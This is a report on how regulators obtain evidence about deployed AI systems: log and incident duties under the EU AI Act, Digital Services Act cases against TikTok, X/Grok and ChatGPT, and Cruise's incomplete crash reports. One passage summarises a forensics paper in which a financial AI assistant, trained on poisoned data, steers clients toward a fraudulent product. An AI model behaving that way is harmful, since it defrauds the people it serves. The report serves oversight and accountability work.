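| Build a system that can log events (Article 12) | Provider | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Keep logs for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26(6)) | Provider and deployer, each for the logs it controls | The same dates |
| Give authorities access to logs (Article 21(2)) | Provider | The same dates |
| Monitor performance after sale (Article 72) | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
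| Report serious incidents (Articles 73 and 75(1a)) | Provider, or a deployer that can't reach the provider | 2 August 2026 |
| Retain data when the AI Office orders it (Article 75a(6)(b)) | Companies whose systems the AI Office supervises | 2 August 2026 |

Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including log retention and monitoring requirement* also gives dates for monitoring and incident reports, but both duties concern only high-risk systems, and the article that determines which systems are high-risk doesn't apply until December 2027. The hiring tool's provider therefore probably has nothing to report yet. If it sells the tool before that date, the exemption for older systems also frees it from the duties on logs, monitoring and incidents until it significantly changes the tool's design.

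The AI Office can also issue a retention order for systems that aren't high-risk. For example, it could issue one while investigating a chatbot under the ban on non-consensual sexual images, which took effect on 2 December 2026.

### When a provider must report an incident

A provider must report a serious incident to the authority in the country where it happened, according to the European Commission's *Article 73* page. The report is due as soon as the provider has established a likely causal link between its system and the incident, and no later than 15 days after it learns of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which harms people's collective interests in several countries. A provider that needs more time can send an incomplete report first.

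Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination by the hiring tool could count. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) would limit reporting to breaches that interfere significantly with these rights "on a large scale", such as a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender. A single unfair rejection is unlikely to qualify, but a pattern of them might. Somebody has to find that pattern in the records, and the 15 days to report it begin only when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. A provider that rarely examines its records will have little to report, but it may be in breach of its duty to monitor.

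A deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider immediately, which under the draft means within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, the deployer must take over the provider's reporting duties.

Under Article 75(1a), the incident report for a system supervised by the AI Office goes to the Office, which passes the information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If an American developer has its representative in Ireland and its hiring assistant harms applicants in Portugal, the Irish authority will learn of the incident, but Article 75(1a) doesn't require the Office to tell the Portuguese authority.

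After reporting, the provider must investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. The draft guidance lists changes to log files, overwritten training data and disabled monitoring tools as signs of such an alteration.

This rule protects evidence only partly. It covers changes that a provider makes while investigating, so routine deletion of old logs arguably falls outside it. A provider may also make such changes once it has informed the authorities, unless they order it not to.

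### A decision in March and a complaint in October

Suppose the hiring tool goes on sale in January 2028, after the log duties have started.

- **6 March 2028:** The tool gives an applicant a score of 0.43. The employer's cut-off is 0.5, and she is not on the shortlist.
- **June:** The provider retrains the model and overwrites the old version.
- **7 September:** The provider and the employer delete their logs from early March.
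- **9 October:** The applicant hears that several other women with similar experience were also unsuccessful, and complains to the market surveillance authority.
- **November:** The authority asks the provider for the log and learns that it no longer exists.

Both companies have kept the log for the minimum six months. The authority could argue that this was too short, because the period must be "appropriate to the intended purpose" and rejected applicants may take longer to discover discrimination. The provider would answer that data protection law requires it to delete CVs it no longer needs. The Act doesn't specify how long beyond the minimum a hiring log should be kept, so the authority would struggle to show that the deletion was unlawful.

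The applicant still has her CV. If the provider had kept the March version of the model, the authority could probably have recovered her score by running the CV through it, provided it also had the job description and the settings that the employer used. Now the authority can test only the June version, and a fair result from that version is little evidence that the March version was fair. The duty to keep logs doesn't require a provider to keep old versions of its model.

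If the authority had received a complaint in August, it could have requested the log and copied it. The AI Act gives national authorities no express power to order a company to keep data while they prepare a request. Article 75a(6)(b) gives the AI Office this power for the systems it supervises. If the tool had been a language-model developer's own hiring assistant, the Office could have ordered the developer in August to keep everything relevant.

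Even that order wouldn't have covered the records of an employer outside the developer's corporate group. The national authority would have had to obtain those records before September.

### Who holds the evidence

Article 74(12) gives authorities a right to full access to documentation and the data used to develop a system, but it doesn't mention logs or monitoring data. To get records of use from a provider, an authority has to rely on Article 21(2). For a deployer's records, it can use Article 26(12), which only requires cooperation, and its general power to demand documents and data. That general power should be enough to get an employer's logs, though the employer could dispute how many it has to hand over.

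Article 16(e), reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires a provider to keep logs only "when under their control". If a hiring tool runs on the provider's servers, the provider has the scores, while the employer knows whom it interviewed and hired and where a recruiter overruled the tool. An assessor needs both sets of information to judge the tool's decisions. If the tool runs on the employer's computers, the provider may control no logs, in which case the authority can't request any from it under Article 21(2).

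Employers don't have to routinely send their half of the records to the provider. Article 26(5) requires deployers to inform providers "where relevant", and Article 72 mentions data that deployers may supply. Providers can ask for more in their contracts, but employers may not want to reveal how often their recruiters made mistakes.

Responsibility for monitoring can also move from the provider to the deployer. Under Article 25, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider if the system remains high-risk. In Ferrario's example, the hospital's engineers changed the triage system through an API, without the original provider's direct oversight. If their changes were substantial, the hospital took on the provider's duties to monitor the system and report incidents. Until somebody settles whether they were, the hospital and the original provider may each assume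 that the other is doing the monitoring.

Logs also lack some of the information an assessor needs. A hiring log will rarely contain applicants' ethnic origin, so nobody can use it alone to compare rejection rates between ethnic groups. Article 4a(2) lets deployers process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but under the same conditions as providers. An authority would therefore face the same difficulty as a notified body that wants to check the labels.

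Police forces must document each use of face recognition on recorded images and give the documentation to the market surveillance and data protection authorities on request. The police may leave out sensitive operational data, so the authorities can't be sure they have seen the most important cases.

### Whether a log can prove what happened

Even a complete log may not be enough to answer a legal question. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, examines yes-or-no questions about specific events, such as whether a person could have intervened. A log is sufficient for such a question if some procedure can derive the correct answer from its contents. Janssen argues that such a log must classify events in legally relevant terms, for example by marking a file as protected data. It must also record the relation the answer depends on, such as where a piece of information came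 from or whether someone's authority was still valid.

Janssen gives the example of two AI agents in the same company. One is allowed to read confidential files about a deal, and the other is allowed to send messages to a trading desk. An ordinary log lists their actions separately and shows each agent doing something it was allowed to do. The company has a problem only if information from the files reached the traders, which this log can't show. A log that tracks where the contents of each message came from could show it, unless a person copied the information from one screen to another.

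Suppose the hiring tool's log contains a score at 14:02 and a recruiter's click on "confirm" at 14:03. The AI Act requires effective human oversight, but the log doesn't show whether the recruiter was allowed to overrule the tool or had opened the CV. Janssen concludes that a log may satisfy Article 12 without showing that effective oversight was possible.

The argument is sound but partly true by definition. Janssen assumes a plain log that lacks certain information, then shows that nobody can use it to answer questions that depend on that information. Janssen acknowledges that the point would be trivial if companies' logs already contained the missing details. The paper describes an experiment to compare experts using plain logs, logs with relations, and logs with both features, but nobody had run it as of July.

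Investigators can also fill gaps from other sources. The employer's written procedures might state that recruiters may overrule the tool, and the recruiter can explain what she did. Janssen's criterion does not cover statistical questions such as discrimination, for which an authority needs records of thousands of decisions more than a fuller account of one.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes a log of how people and AI work together. It would record when authority passes between them, when a person checks the system, how they correct errors, and who makes the final decision. For the hiring tool, this would capture much of what happens between the score and the click.

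*DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) is a benchmark that measures the mistake of treating a log's existence as proof that it is adequate. It contains 64 artificial cases, many with information removed. A simple method that accepted any record of an agent's actions overstated what the evidence could establish in 75 percent of cases. A method that checked for specific facts, such as who acted and under what authority, never overstated the evidence, but its average accuracy was only 56 percent. The 75 percent figure depends on how many defective records the benchmark contains, so it isn't an estimate of how often real logs fall short.

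An investigator also has to know which version of a system produced the recorded result. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* ranks nine kinds of evidence by how quickly they disappear. A model's activations disappear first, sometimes within a single request. The full text given to the model, including hidden instructions and retrieved documents, is usually lost unless somebody logs it. Training data last longest and are often the best evidence of a fault's origin, but they generally stay with the original developer.

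In the paper's main example, an AI assistant at a financial firm steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm's logs show that the recorded policy checks ran as configured. The developer traces the behaviour with high confidence to poisoned training examples. The regulator begins with only the assistant's outputs and whatever the firm provides, and finds that the developer has since updated the model. The regulator can show that the assistant behaved harmfully, but not whether the cause was in the model or its inputs.

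An EU authority would be in a stronger position because it can demand logs and training data for high-risk systems, but it would still have to show that it was examining the model that caused the harm. The paper calls for "model version attestation", a verifiable record that links an output to the exact model, settings and retrieved documents behind it. Article 12 doesn't expressly require such a record, although signed answers from a secure enclave could provide part of it.

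The company under investigation usually writes and stores the log, so it could tamper with it. To make changes detectable, the company can include in each entry a hash of the previous one. If someone changes an old entry, it will no longer match the hash stored in the next entry. If the company also gives an outsider the latest hash every week, it can't later change the entries that hash covers and secretly recompute the hashes. These measures can't recover events that the company never logged.

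### Proposals for continuing access

An authority that waits for a complaint before requesting logs may be too late, and its tests cover only the version it receives. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose continuous automated monitoring of things that change quickly, such as an API's behaviour, with extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident. Less frequent checks would cover a company's management and safety culture.

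**A live interface** would let an assessor test the working system at any time. An authority could send a hiring tool 1,000 test CVs a day and see within hours if an update changed the scores. At that rate, it would need about 30 days to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure that affects one in 10,000 CVs. The provider might learn to recognise the test CVs, and any version that runs on customers' computers would need a secure connection.

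**Samples of real records** avoid the recognition problem because they come from decisions the tool has already made. Suppose independent recruiters review 200 randomly chosen decisions each month. If the tool agrees with them 85 percent of the time, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, so a fall to 70 percent would be obvious. At five minutes a decision, the review takes about 17 hours. Finding rare failures requires reviewing many more decisions, and 30,000 would take 2,500 hours.

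An assessor can reduce the number of reviews needed by concentrating on suspicious cases. If 80 percent of the failures occur among the 5 percent of applicants with scores closest to the cut-off, about 1,900 reviews from that group would give the same 95 percent chance of finding a failure. This works only if the assessor has guessed correctly where the failures are. Reviewing applicants near the cut-off would miss the hypothetical rule that rejects people with career gaps before the model has scored them.

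If certificates lapsed when a system changed, customers would know when an assessment no longer applies. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state the assumptions they depend on and to expire automatically when a key one no longer holds. A certificate for the stadium system might specify the model's hash, a range of permitted thresholds and a maximum rate of false alarms. The AI Act already requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but someone must first decide that a modification is substantial.

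Automatic expiry has drawbacks. A provider that updates its software every week can't repeat a full assessment each time, and it might delay a security fix to keep its certificate. Looser conditions would reduce this problem but could let harmful changes through. In Ferrario's triage example, the system's accuracy stayed stable while its explanations stopped being useful to doctors and families, so a certificate that depended only on accuracy would have remained valid. The hiring tool has no outside certificate to lapse.

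Continuing access also raises privacy objections. Keeping records longer leaves more CVs and photographs for a thief to steal, and a permanent connection could let the state observe people who have done nothing to attract its attention. Detailed records of human oversight would let employers monitor their recruiters as well as the tool. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but they don't need the workers' consent.

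Some of these risks are avoidable. An interface could return only totals, and an authority could take small random samples instead of copying whole logs. After six months, the hiring tool's provider could delete each CV but keep its score, the software version, the settings and a hash of the CV made with a secret number. The applicant who complains in October could supply her own copy. If its hash matches the stored one and the provider has kept the March model, the authority can repeat the decision without the provider having kept her CV past six months. The remaining record might still count as personal data, so the provider would need a legal basis for keeping it.

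In its guidance on monitoring plans, the Commission could recommend that providers state how many real decisions they will review, how long they will keep old model versions, and which changes will trigger a new test. Because the Omnibus replaced the binding template with guidance, a provider could choose a different plan, but it would have to be ready to explain to an authority why that plan was adequate.

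## Recommender systems and chatbots under the Digital Services Act

The AI Act's duties to keep logs start in December 2027 at the earliest. But the *Digital Services Act* (DSA; European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2022) already lets the European Commission examine the algorithms of the largest online services while people are using them. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population.

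Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act* that these services must assess the "systemic risks" that arise from their design, including their algorithms. The term is broader in the DSA than in the AI Act, and covers illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights, children and mental health. The services must also take effective measures against these risks, and the Commission can fine a company that fails to do so up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

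Many of these services use a recommender system, which chooses what each user sees next. It typically predicts which items a user will watch or like, shows those first, and learns from the user's response. Suppose weight-loss videos make up 5 percent of a new user's feed, and each one the user watches to the end raises the odds of another by 3 percent. After the user has finished 100 of them, weight-loss videos make up about half of the feed (0.05/0.95 × 1.03^100 ≈ 1, or even odds). An assessor who watched a new account for ten minutes would probably miss this shift.

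### What the Commission and auditors can demand

Article 72, which Prighter's *Monitoring actions* (2025) reproduces, lets the Commission order a company to give access to its databases and algorithms, explain them, and keep relevant documents. The Commission doesn't have to try other methods first, whereas a market surveillance authority must do so before it asks for source code under the AI Act. Article 72 doesn't mention a model's weights, but a recommender that learns from users can't rank anything without them, so the Commission has a good argument that "algorithms" includes weights.

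Article 40 lets the Commission, or the national regulator where the company is established, request any data needed to check compliance. They may use the data only for that purpose, according to Prighter's *Data access and scrutiny*. The company must also explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its recommender. For the invented feed, the Commission could ask whether the engineers had tried an increase smaller than 3 percent and, if so, what happened.

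Commission officials can also inspect a company's premises under Article 69 of the DSA. They may copy records, seal rooms, question staff and require explanations of the company's IT systems and algorithms. Outside experts can help with the inspection.

Article 37 requires each of these companies to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks compliance with the DSA's duties and with any codes of conduct the company has joined. The company must give the auditor all relevant data and access to its premises, and must answer the auditor's questions. The Commission's audit rules, which Eurlexa reproduces, also cover data sources, storage and explanations of how the company's algorithmic systems interact. An auditor could therefore run test accounts on the invented feed and compare the results with the company's own records.

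### TikTok's "rabbit holes"

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's "For You" feed breaches the DSA (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). According to the Commission, the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, and this "rabbit hole" effect can harm vulnerable adults and minors when the videos concern sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission alleges that TikTok neither assessed this risk properly nor took effective measures against it.

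*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that investigators deliberately examined videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's own rules. These included "what I eat in a day" videos, which may be harmless individually but harmful in long sequences. Officials said they had obtained internal documents and data from TikTok. Psychologists, psychiatrists and system-design specialists helped them study roughly 20,000 videos. The officials keep their test methods secret so that platforms can't adapt to them. One official said the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm".

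Test accounts can measure what a feed recommends. An investigator could have 200 accounts watch weight-loss videos to the end and then press "not interested". Half would keep watching any that still appeared, and the other half would skip them. If the videos came back only for the accounts that kept watching, that would indicate that the feed gives more weight to viewing time than to the button.

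The Commission reached a similar conclusion. Its press release, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), states that TikTok's algorithm prioritises viewing time over a user's choice to see less of something. Martin adds that, according to the Commission, refreshing the feed helped only briefly.

TikTok's 2025 risk report contains some information about what the company knew of the risk and how it assessed it, which test accounts can't establish. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines the report. In it, TikTok acknowledged that repeated exposure to similar videos can harm well-being even when each video follows the platform's rules. But it gave a single set of ratings to a broad category that also includes dangerous challenges and social comparison, rating the risk medium-high before its safeguards and medium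 after them.

TikTok's main safeguard against repetition is "dispersion", which is meant to avoid showing a series of similar videos. TikTok supported the lower rating partly with figures on videos it had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola points out that dispersion applies to videos TikTok permits, so removal figures can't show whether it works. The report also doesn't specify how much repetition TikTok tolerates.

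TikTok may hold much better evidence. Martin cites Bloomberg's account of an internal review, which found that TikTok had withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects from a control group of about 10 percent of its users. The group included a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. If TikTok chose the group at random, comparing it with other users would directly measure how much the changes reduced repetition. An outside tester can't make that comparison without knowing who was in which group, but the Commission can demand the records. The officials didn't say which internal data they had obtained.

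TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they misrepresented how its platform works. It also said users have direct control over what they see. The company can now examine the Commission's file and reply in writing before any final decision. It may object to the secret test methods, because it can hardly dispute a measured rate of repetition without knowing how the test accounts behaved.

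The Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations, rely more on users' stated preferences, and test the algorithm regularly. These tests would give the Commission and auditors new results to request.

### X's recommender system and Grok

The Commission opened its investigation of X in December 2023. In January 2025 it asked for internal documents on the recommender system and recent changes to it. It also ordered X to keep documents about future changes until the end of that year, and requested access to some of X's commercial APIs. Investigators could use this access to measure how widely posts spread and compare the results with X's explanation.

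Retention orders matter because a platform can change its recommender at any time. The Commission can learn little about how an earlier version behaved by testing the current one, so it may need the old model or good records of it.

In January 2026 the Commission ordered X to keep internal documents and data about the chatbot Grok until 31 December 2026, according to *EU Orders X to Preserve Grok AI Records Through 2026* (Munene). X users had been asking Grok to undress real people in photographs, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 23,000 sexual abuse images of children.

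On 26 January the Commission opened a formal investigation into whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). It also extended the 2023 case, which now includes X's switch to a Grok-based recommender, as IT-Online reports.

The DSA requires a platform to carry out a new risk assessment before it adds a function likely to have a critical impact on its risks. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk. One report classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

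X might answer that it didn't have to include Grok in its reports because Grok is a separate service. Vergnolle concluded from the legal and technical links between the two that Grok, in each of its three variants, is either part of X or a related system. If she is right, the reports themselves are strong evidence of a breach. To judge whether X's safeguards were reasonable, the Commission would still need internal records, such as tests of the image tool before release and any warnings from staff.

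Little is public about what the Commission has found in X's documents, and on 3 December Vergnolle still described the investigation as undecided. The order to keep the Grok records expires at the end of the month unless the Commission extends it.

**Researchers' access to data.** Article 40(12) gives qualifying researchers a right to publicly accessible data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for restricting this access, according to Digital Watch's *EU DSA fine against X heads to court in key test case*. The Commission objected to X's ban on collecting such data automatically and required X to submit an action plan for fixing the problem.

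Elon Musk, X and xAI Holdings each appealed on 16 February 2026, according to Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA*. EUR-Lex's *X.AI Holdings v Commission* (2026) summarises one appeal, in which the company argues that the Commission read requirements into Article 40(12) that the article doesn't contain. The company also alleges that the Commission relied on undisclosed evidence and denied it full access to the file. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the United States has announced it will join the case on Musk's side.

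If the court accepts the first argument, platforms will have more freedom to decide how researchers get public data. A ruling on access to the file could also affect the TikTok case, because the Commission might have to reveal more about its secret tests.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It was the first generative AI service to come under the DSA's strictest rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that can, in principle, search all websites and that returns results in any format. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because web search is only one of the ways it responds to users, according to the press release reprinted in EACCNY's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under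 Digital Services Act*.

The additional duties begin four months after the Commission notified OpenAI. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) puts the deadline at the end of December, while the Commission puts it in January 2027.

| Power or duty | What it could provide | When it applies to ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (Article 34) | OpenAI's own analysis of the risks | Around the start of January 2027 |
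| Data for regulators (Article 40) | Data and explanations needed to check compliance | The same |
| Data for researchers (Article 40) | Public data, and non-public data for vetted researchers | The same |
| Yearly audit (Article 37) | An outside auditor's findings | The duty starts at the same time; the first audit should follow within about a year |
| Inspections and access to algorithms (Articles 69 and 72) | Records, databases, algorithms and staff explanations | Arguably since designation |

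The four-month delay applies to the extra duties of very large services. It doesn't expressly cover Articles 69 and 72, which are in the DSA's chapter on enforcement. The Commission could therefore argue that it can already use its powers under those articles to check whether ChatGPT complies with the general duties it had before its designation. The Commission can't yet investigate a breach of the new duties.

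It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. OpenAI declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, but *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) notes that this figure counts only users of ChatGPT's search function. ChatGPT may answer a question about depression with links to web pages one day and without searching the next. The Commission can clearly examine the answer with links, but OpenAI might contest the Commission's power to examine the one produced without a search.

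Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that the chat function may be a "related system", which OpenAI's risk assessment would have to include. They add that even if it isn't, the assessment has to consider how OpenAI designed the underlying model, because training data and the ranking of sources affect the information people receive. As a point against including the chat function, they mention that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging service. This comparison seems weak if the same model writes both the chat and search answers, because the Commission can't fully assess the search function without examining that model.

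The designation could help the Commission get ChatGPT's training data. The Commission's rules for testing general-purpose models under the AI Act list weights but not training data, whereas Article 72 of the DSA covers "databases". OpenAI could object that the Commission needs only the data relevant to systemic risks from the search service. If the Commission used Article 40 instead, it couldn't reuse the data to enforce the AI Act, even though the AI Office also supervises AI systems inside very large search engines.

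Researchers will probably get less data from ChatGPT than from a social network, because most conversations are private and Article 40(12) covers only public data. Vetted researchers can request non-public data to study systemic risks. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this route to investigate whether Google's AI-written summaries take readers away from news sites. But some countries have seen few applications. PPC Land reports that the German regulator had received eight by the end of 2025, and that applicants withdrew six of them.

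Any case against OpenAI is likely to take time. The Commission fined the online shop Temu €200 million in May 2026 for failing to assess the risks from illegal products, almost exactly two years after designating it.

### How far to trust the yearly audits

The company under audit chooses and pays the auditor, but the DSA prohibits some conflicts of interest. An auditor may not sell the company other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before or after the audit. It may not audit the same company for more than ten consecutive years, and its fee may not depend on the result.

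These rules still allow the company to hire a different auditor next year. An auditor who could get nine more contracts has a reason to avoid a negative opinion, even though this year's fee is safe. This incentive would be weaker if the Commission chose the auditor and charged the company.

An audit's quality also depends on what the auditor checks. TikTok's 2025 risk report could pass if the auditor checks only that the company described and rated the risk of repeated content and listed a safeguard. It should fail if the auditor checks whether the evidence supports the rating, because the removal figures don't measure repetition. An auditor who began with X's risk reports could also miss Grok, but would notice that the reports omit it by starting from a list of everything users can do on X. Brundage and colleagues' "completeness problem" therefore arises even when the auditor has a legal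 right to all relevant data.

The evidence the Commission listed in an earlier case suggests that audits played a limited part. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive features, such as endless scrolling, breached the Act. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* lists risk reports, internal data and documents, replies to information requests, scientific research and interviews with experts, but doesn't mention TikTok's audits. The list isn't exhaustive, but the Commission would probably have cited any audit finding that TikTok's safeguards had failed.

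Auditors also lack the Commission's powers to settle disputes over access. Suppose a platform gives its auditor the overall results of an experiment but withholds individual viewing histories, citing data protection law. The auditor can't fine the platform or search its offices. If the missing records prevent it from reaching an opinion, it must explain why in its report. The Commission can then demand the records itself, or treat the refusal as a breach of the duty to cooperate. But if the auditor accepts the overall results as sufficient, it has no dispute to report, so outsiders might never learn that it received less than it asked for.

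Companies may remove confidential information from the published audit and risk reports, but they must send the Commission the full versions and explain the redactions. They can also wait to publish a risk report until three months after they receive the audit, so OpenAI's first assessment of ChatGPT, due around January 2027, might not be public until spring 2028.

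## Crash evidence from automated vehicles

A regulator can have a right to evidence and still get an incomplete account from the company that holds it. Cruise, a subsidiary of the carmaker General Motors (GM), gave three American agencies incomplete accounts in October 2023, after one of its driverless taxis ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco. The agencies were California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had given Cruise its permit for driverless cars; the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulated the taxi service; and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that deals with vehicle defects.

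### What the car recorded

Cruise and GM commissioned the fullest account, a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent (Cruise, 2024). Exponent had the car's camera footage, its sensor data and records of how its software had interpreted them.

A Nissan with a human driver hit the woman first and threw her into the Cruise car's lane. The Cruise car struck her about 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did, having slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 miles per hour. It stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then drove on for about 20 feet with her underneath, reaching 7.7 miles per hour. It came to rest 8.8 seconds after first touching her.

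The records also showed why the car moved again. Just before the impact, the laser sensors that help to locate a collision detected only the woman's raised leg. The software located her beside the car and registered a side collision, so it tried to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but the software did not recognise this because of an error in its map. The car stopped because one rear wheel had turned a different distance from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction.

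Exponent concluded that a human driver probably couldn't have avoided hitting the woman either, but that an attentive one wouldn't have driven on without checking what had happened. Cruise's software was therefore most clearly to blame for the car's second movement, which Cruise didn't mention to the three agencies the next day.

### What Cruise showed the agencies

Within minutes of the crash, Cruise had a 14-second video that ended before the dragging. A 45-second video from nine cameras showed the dragging and was ready at 2:14 a.m., but employees didn't get a link to it until 6:28. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the meetings with officials began. Cruise planned to play the longer video and wait for questions.

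| Agency | What happened on 3 October | When it received the 45-second video |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | The video stalled during an online meeting | The same afternoon |
| DMV | Most Cruise participants say they played the full video, with interruptions; the DMV says the footage ended at the first stop | 13 October |
| CPUC | A Cruise employee described the crash by phone; he says he offered to show the video, which the CPUC's analyst denies | 19 October |
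| San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies | The full video played without interruption | They watched it on 3 October |

The city officials noticed the second movement and asked whether the car had driven on with the woman underneath. Cruise said yes. The other agencies would probably have noticed it too if they had seen the same footage clearly, but it reached them over one engineer's home internet connection. At least two participants recalled that during the NHTSA meeting the engineer also paused the video after the impact to take questions and never resumed it.

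NHTSA's rules required a written description of "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". About an hour after sending NHTSA the video, Cruise filed its first report, which a paralegal had drafted and which left out the dragging. In a second report about a week later, Cruise stated that there were no updates. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise did not describe the dragging in any of these crash reports until 3 November.

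The DMV had no written report to compare with the video. It had a form for companies to describe collisions, but Cruise understood the form to apply only to cars on a testing permit. This car was operating under a commercial deployment permit, so on Cruise's reading, the DMV required less paperwork for cars that carried paying passengers.

### How the omission came to light

NHTSA found the second movement in the video it had received. The California DMV's *GM Cruise Order of Suspension Driverless Testing* states that the department learned of the movement only from another government agency, which the order doesn't name.

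On 10 October the DMV asked for all nine camera views, starting 60 seconds before the car hit the woman. Three days later Cruise presented a nine-minute video with six views. The video left out the low front cameras, which showed the impact and the second movement most clearly. An official asked where the nine-camera view was, and Cruise uploaded the 45-second video that day.

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) had asked for video on 5 October and given Cruise 14 days to answer, all of which Cruise used. Its written answer mentioned that the car had tried to pull over, but did not say that the woman was under it. Meanwhile, the CPUC had heard from the DMV that a longer video existed, according to the CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023).

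NHTSA, a federal agency, already held the 45-second video when the two state agencies asked Cruise for footage. To prevent such gaps between agencies, the CPUC required operators to send it every report that DMV regulations required. The rule helped little here because Cruise thought those regulations didn't require it to describe this crash.

### The penalties

The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. It said that the car's behaviour was unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV wrote that Cruise's omission of information hindered its ability to evaluate the cars "effectively and timely". Cruise then stopped driverless operations everywhere and recalled the software in 950 vehicles.

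- **The CPUC** fined Cruise $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days during which it withheld information. This was the maximum, according to Claims Journal (2024).
- **NHTSA** imposed a civil penalty of $1.5 million in September 2024. It also required two years of regular reports on mileage, software updates and traffic violations. Cruise's review of its earlier crash reports found four others that needed more detail.
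- **Federal prosecutors** charged Cruise with a crime. It agreed to pay $500,000 and accept three years of supervision in return for a deferred prosecution.

These fines add up to about $2.1 million. Cruise paid the injured woman $8 million, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident But Avoids Independent Investigation* (2024). The suspension probably hurt the company more than any fine, because it immediately ended the driverless taxi service in its home city. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

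Cruise's intent is harder to determine. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and found that the evidence didn't establish an intention to mislead. But ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

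Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but no regulators. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that GM was also a client of the firm and that the report does not cover GM's internal discussions. State regulators rejected calls for an independent investigation, SFist reports, so the public still depends largely on an account that the company paid for.

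The CPUC didn't need to settle intent because its rules prohibit misleading the commission by leaving out essential facts, even unintentionally. Such a rule helps regulators that depend on a company's account, since the evidence of what employees intended is usually in the company's own messages.

### NHTSA's reporting order

Cruise had to submit its written reports to NHTSA under a standing order that the agency first issued in 2021. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It applies to the companies on an attached list, which includes carmakers, robotaxi operators and suppliers such as Bosch and NVIDIA.

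The order covers automated driving systems, which can do all the driving in at least some conditions, and Level 2 driver-assistance systems, which can steer and control speed but require the human driver to stay fully engaged.

A company must report a crash on a public road if it meets two conditions. First, the system must have been engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash, so a company can't avoid reporting because the system switched itself off just before impact. Second, the crash must have caused a death, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, a crash also meets the second condition if a vehicle had to be towed away.

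The deadline runs from the day the company has notice of the crash, and a news story or a customer's complaint counts as notice. The company can't wait until it has verified the facts or established that its software was at fault.

| | Version in force at the time of the Cruise crash | Version in force since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First report of a serious crash | Within one day | Within five days |
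| Second report | On the tenth day | None |
| Later updates | By the 15th of the month after the company receives important new information | The same, but only for nine listed items |

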